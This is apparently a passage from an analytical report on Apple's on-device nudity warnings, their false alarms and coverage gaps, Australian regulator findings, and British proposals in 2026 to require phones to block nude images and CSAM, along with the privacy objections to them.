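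The demand about iCloud concerns a similar gap. Levy and Robinson report that in 2021, tips from technology companies led British police to arrest or formally interview more than 6,500 people and helped protect over 8,700 children. A warning that stays on the phone produces no such tip unless someone chooses to report the picture.

Richard Pursey, the chief executive of SafeToNet, told TechRadar that Apple's latest changes were "genuine progress" and advised parents to switch them on, but objected that the protection remains inside Apple's own apps (*Apple's new child safety features don't get to where the harm is*, 2026). SafeToNet sells competing technology, so he has a commercial interest in this criticism. Still, Apple's documentation largely supports him on coverage, since Apple leaves adoption to the makers of other apps.

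It is harder to say how much of the harm this misses. Levy and Robinson explain that offenders look for services where they can find and contact children they don't know, which suggests that grooming often starts on social media. But Parsons cites Alex Stamos, who had worked at Yahoo and Facebook, as saying that predators there routinely tried to move conversations to Apple's Messages to escape detection. A warning in Messages could still reach a child when the offender asks for a picture.

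Apple could close the gap by having the operating system check pictures in every app. That would meet Pursey's objection, but it would increase the risk that most worried Abelson and colleagues when they considered where to put a scanner. Software at that level could monitor every app, and an attacker who found a bug in it might gain control of the whole phone.

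## What users, regulators and governments have observed

### A mistake about a dog

In 2021, critics cited Tumblr's flagging of puppies to show how a nudity filter can go wrong. Apple's own software has since made a similar mistake. 404 Media's *Apple's iMessage Scanning Flagged a Video of My Friend's Dog as Nudity* describes a video of a dog lying on her back, with some of her nipples visible, while her owner rubs her chest. Sensitive Content Warning blurred the video in iMessage, and the recipient had to tap past the words "This may be sensitive" to see it.

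The case shows that the detection makes mistakes, but not how often, because nobody counted the dog videos that arrived unblurred. Press stories are also more likely to cover false alarms than missed nudity. People notice when a phone blurs a dog, but if the classifier misses a nude picture, no warning appears and the recipient has little reason to tell a journalist.

When nude pictures are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. In a second invented example, a child's phone checks 3,000 images, 3 of them nude, and the classifier catches 95% of the nude images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 30 of its 33 warnings would be false. Catching every nude image would barely change that, but cutting the false alarm rate to about 0.1% would make about half the warnings right.

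The result also depends on how many of a child's images are nude. If 300 of the 3,000 images were nude, about nine in ten of the same classifier's warnings would be correct. Some families could therefore find it reliable while others find it useless.

### What Apple told the Australian regulator

In July 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, ordered Apple and seven other companies to report every six months for two years on how they deal with child sexual exploitation and sextortion. eSafety says a company that doesn't respond risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. Apple's answers therefore carry more weight than its publicity, though the public mostly sees them in the regulator's summaries.

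The first report in the series, eSafety's *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025), distinguishes abuse material that has already been confirmed and fingerprinted ("known") from material that has not ("new").

In the first half of 2025, before iOS 26, Communication Safety was on by default only for users who had declared that they were under 13, according to Apple's answers in eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*. Everyone else had to opt in, so teenagers with Child Accounts probably did not have it on by default, at least in Australia. Apple planned to extend the default to all under-18s, and eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* confirms that the default covered under-18s by the second half of the year.

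Apple used no tools to detect new abuse material on any of its services in the first half of 2025 and relied on user reports instead. It did not analyse the language of messages for signs of sextortion in either half of the year.

Apple brought nudity detection to live FaceTime calls in September 2025, yet eSafety found that in the second half of that year only Microsoft used tools to detect live abuse in video calls. eSafety's description of Communication Safety mentions FaceTime video messages but not calls. eSafety may count only tools built to identify abuse, which would exclude a general nudity check. Before Skype closed in May 2025, it had gone further in some regions by cutting off high-risk users' video when its software detected abuse.

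Apple's check would also miss some of the worst cases. If one adult abuses a child on camera while another adult watches, both may be using adult accounts with the warnings switched off.

### What the regulator still wants

The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, welcomed the expansion of Communication Safety but was disappointed that a company as mature as Apple still did not look for new abuse material. She attributed the industry's slow progress on live abuse to a lack of will rather than a lack of technical ability.

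Her office's most specific criticism concerns sextortion over iMessage, which it considers a high-risk service. eSafety received 2,206 sextortion complaints between July and December 2025. Children most often named TikTok as the place where the offender first contacted them, and Telegram, iMessage and Snapchat as the places where they received the threat. This fits the older observation that offenders move children from social media to Apple's Messages, so a warning there is well placed. However, the figures cover only complaints, and most came from adults, for whom Apple's filter is off by default.

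The regulator also found gaps in Apple's reporting option. A child whose account gives the wrong age may have neither the warnings nor the option. Even with the warnings on, the option appears only when the phone flags a nude picture. A victim therefore can't use it if the blackmailer obtained a picture on a dating app and sends only written threats over iMessage, or is bluffing and has no picture. When there is a picture on iMessage, it may be the victim's own, and eSafety thinks that having to send it to Apple may discourage victims from reporting.

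Apple could close most of these gaps without scanning anything more, by letting people report any message as blackmail.

The regulator's call for language analysis is harder to meet. The tools it has in mind estimate how likely a message is to follow a known blackmail script, and can then pass it to a human reviewer. Because iMessage is end-to-end encrypted, Apple would have to run such a tool on the phone, and sending the results to reviewers would reveal private messages. A warning shown only to the user would avoid that, but it would still have to be accurate. The chat service Discord ended its trial of such a tool because the tool's signals were not accurate enough.

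Snap's answers include a rare measurement of what teenagers do with a safety warning. Snapchat warns users aged 13 to 17 about messages from people who may pose a risk, such as strangers with no friends in common. In Australia, 99.64% of the teenagers who received a warning clicked through to the message, and 0.30% used the option to report or block the sender. These figures give reason to doubt that a warning will stop many teenagers from looking, although Snapchat's warning is about the sender rather than a nude picture, and some teenagers may have become more careful without pressing anything.

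### Britain asks for blocking

In December 2025, the British government set a goal of making Britain the first country where children cannot take, share or view nude images online.

On 8 June 2026, then prime minister Keir Starmer gave Apple and Google three months to act. In its announcement, *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, the government praised Apple for introducing age checks in Britain and switching on safety features by default for anyone not verified as over 18, but objected that the detection did not cover the camera, search functions or other companies' messaging services. The government said it would legislate if the companies failed to act, with fines and, as a last resort, possibly criminal liability for executives.

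Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, reported the outcome to Parliament on 8 September. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, Nandy (2026) said both companies had made "significant commitments" and some progress towards blocking, but that these did not "meet the scale of this crisis". She promised a law requiring devices to have built-in protections, and said the government would also require apps used by children to keep out nudity. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that Nandy gave no date for the law. Nandy also said the government would reconsider the need for the law if the companies built the protections themselves.

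The next day her department, DCMS, published the principles behind the law in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). Under these principles, devices must block nude images for everyone under 18 in all their features, including the camera and other companies' apps. The filter must be on by default, and only an adult who passes a robust age check may take, view or send such images.

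### How blocking differs from blurring

Communication Safety checks pictures at certain points, such as when they arrive in Messages, and lets a teenager continue past the warning. A phone that met the government's principles would have to stop the camera from taking a nude photo, the browser from showing one and every messaging app from sending one. The software would need to run in the operating system or in each app, and the child could not dismiss it.

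The government cited HarmBlock as proof that this is achievable, describing software from the British company SafeToNet that can stop a phone from taking a nude picture if the camera detects a child. SafeToNet, which sells the software, says it also works on livestreams and that no data leaves the application. The announcement gives no error rates.

Errors matter more when a phone blocks pictures than when it blurs them. In the example of 3,000 images, a teenager can still open the 30 flagged by mistake if her phone blurs them, but she loses them if it blocks them, unless the law provides some way to appeal. Blocking would also be worse for the child in the EFF's example who photographs her bruises, because a phone that misclassified the photo as nudity would stop her from taking it.

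The plan needs age checks because adults may lawfully take and view nude pictures of themselves and other adults, and a phone can't determine from a picture who is holding it. The government wants devices to treat all users as children until they prove they are adults. ISPreview's *Government look to impose mandatory age verification on UK Smartphones* (2026) therefore stressed that adults who refused the check would own phones that would not take or show nude pictures.

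In return, the checks would stop Apple's defaults from depending on users to give their true age, a weakness that eSafety found. The checks would not help when a child borrows a verified adult's phone.

### Two claims in Nandy's statement

Nandy told MPs that Apple's existing safety features were "preventing a child from receiving or sharing nude imagery on iMessage or FaceTime", according to Hansard's official record, *Online Safety* (2026). However, Apple's rules still let teenagers view and send nude pictures after a warning. Her description is more accurate for children under 13, because of the passcode rule. She may have meant stricter features that Apple has promised but not released, although she listed these protections among those "already in implementation". The June announcement was more accurate in its criticism that existing measures often blur pictures without blocking them.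 MPs who relied on Nandy's description would underestimate how much the law would change things for a sixteen-year-old.

She also said that, according to the IWF, children had generated 91% of "these images" themselves. Hansard marks a correction at this passage. According to DCMS, 91% of the reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024 contained such images. This is a different measure because one report can cover many images.

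"Self-generated" pictures include those that a child takes because someone has groomed or coerced her. This is the main reason for extending the detection to the camera, which Communication Safety does not currently cover. In the IWF's *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'*, hotline head Ngaire Alexander argues that a child could be spared the trauma if devices could not capture or transfer sexual images. The 91% figure shows that such pictures are common among the reports, but not how many a block would prevent. The June plan covered only phones and tablets, so an offender could ask the child to use a laptop instead.

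DCMS also cited a rise in sextortion reports to the IWF's Report Remove service, from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025. Apple was expanding its warnings over the same years. The reports are not limited to Apple's services, and more children may have learned that Report Remove exists, so the rise doesn't show that the warnings failed.

### Privacy and the government's answer

Stanciuc reported that privacy experts objected that the law would mean scanning on the device. The government had already responded in June, saying that companies must introduce the measures "without threatening privacy or collecting any data" and that the device should simply block the content.

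If the law contains that condition, it would rule out automatic reports to Apple or the police, but it would not prevent a later government from asking for other content to be blocked. Critics warned in 2021 that once Apple built such a system, governments would press it to do more. The June announcement gives some support to this fear, because it says Apple had "shown the art of the possible". The promise about data is also in tension with the age check, which requires adults to prove their age, although the company doing the check need not keep the evidence.

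Some supporters of the plan had conditions. The children's charity Barnardo's asked that children who share images be supported and not shamed. David Wright, who runs the online safety charity SWGfL, said the measures must be proportionate and maintain trust, particularly over privacy.

### The campaign for filters on every phone

In November 2026 a cross-party group of MPs and peers called for filters on every phone and tablet, for adults as well as children, that would detect CSAM and obscure it before it reaches the screen, according to a report in the Observer, a British newspaper, summarised in *Großbritannien* (Bergmann, 2026). The filters would also have to stop people from creating or livestreaming CSAM, and a compulsory update would add them to devices already sold. The group's leaders are John Nash, a Conservative peer, and Jess Phillips, a Labour MP who had resigned as safeguarding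 minister in May, partly because she thought the government was hesitating over protections on devices.

The table compares this proposal with Apple's feature and the government's plan.

| | Communication Safety in iOS 27 | Government plan, September 2026 | Cross-party call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose devices | Those of under-18s | Everyone's, until the user proves to be an adult | Everyone's |
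| What the software looks for | Nudity, gore and violence | Nudity | CSAM, including AI-generated images |
| Can the user continue? | Yes from age 13; younger children need a passcode to view nudity | Only after an adult age check | No exemption for adults |

Supporters argue that existing law acts too late. In a March 2026 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the sponsor of a similar amendment said that companies can remove material only after someone has seen it, and that a livestream may be gone within moments. According to Bergmann, Nash's earlier amendments on the subject failed in the Lords, but he planned to try again with a national security bill if the government did not take up the idea.

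Apple's nudity classifier could not detect CSAM on its own, because adults may look at nude pictures of other adults and the filter would have to judge whether the person shown is under 18. Hash matching would avoid that judgement for known images, but it can't detect a new livestream or a newly generated fake. Bergmann points out that the proposals don't specify how accurate the filters must be or what should happen after a false alarm. The great majority of people never have CSAM on their phones, so any alarm they received would be false.

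Bergmann cites Germany's federal police to show how often such systems err. The police found that almost half of about 206,000 tips forwarded from the United States in 2024 had no criminal relevance. This figure is weak evidence about filters on phones, because the tips came through a reporting system and a tip can be irrelevant under German law even if the software made no error.

The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch opposed the idea as "nationwide spyware". Its head of advocacy, Jack Coulson, predicted in *BBC* (2026) that the filters would censor innocent family photos and that someone would later use them for wider surveillance. He also feared that technology companies would train commercial AI models on private images. Such training depends on the images leaving the phone, which this kind of filter does not require.

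Coulson added that the filters would do nothing to bring abusers to justice. That is largely true of a system that only blocks pictures, but making it report those pictures to the police would add to the surveillance he fears. Supporters could reply that blocking is meant to prevent abuse and the spread of images, not to lead to arrests.

Lynch (2026) reported in *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* that, by 1 December, Nandy had said the government was considering requiring software that blocks CSAM on all smartphones. About 50 Labour MPs were reportedly in favour.
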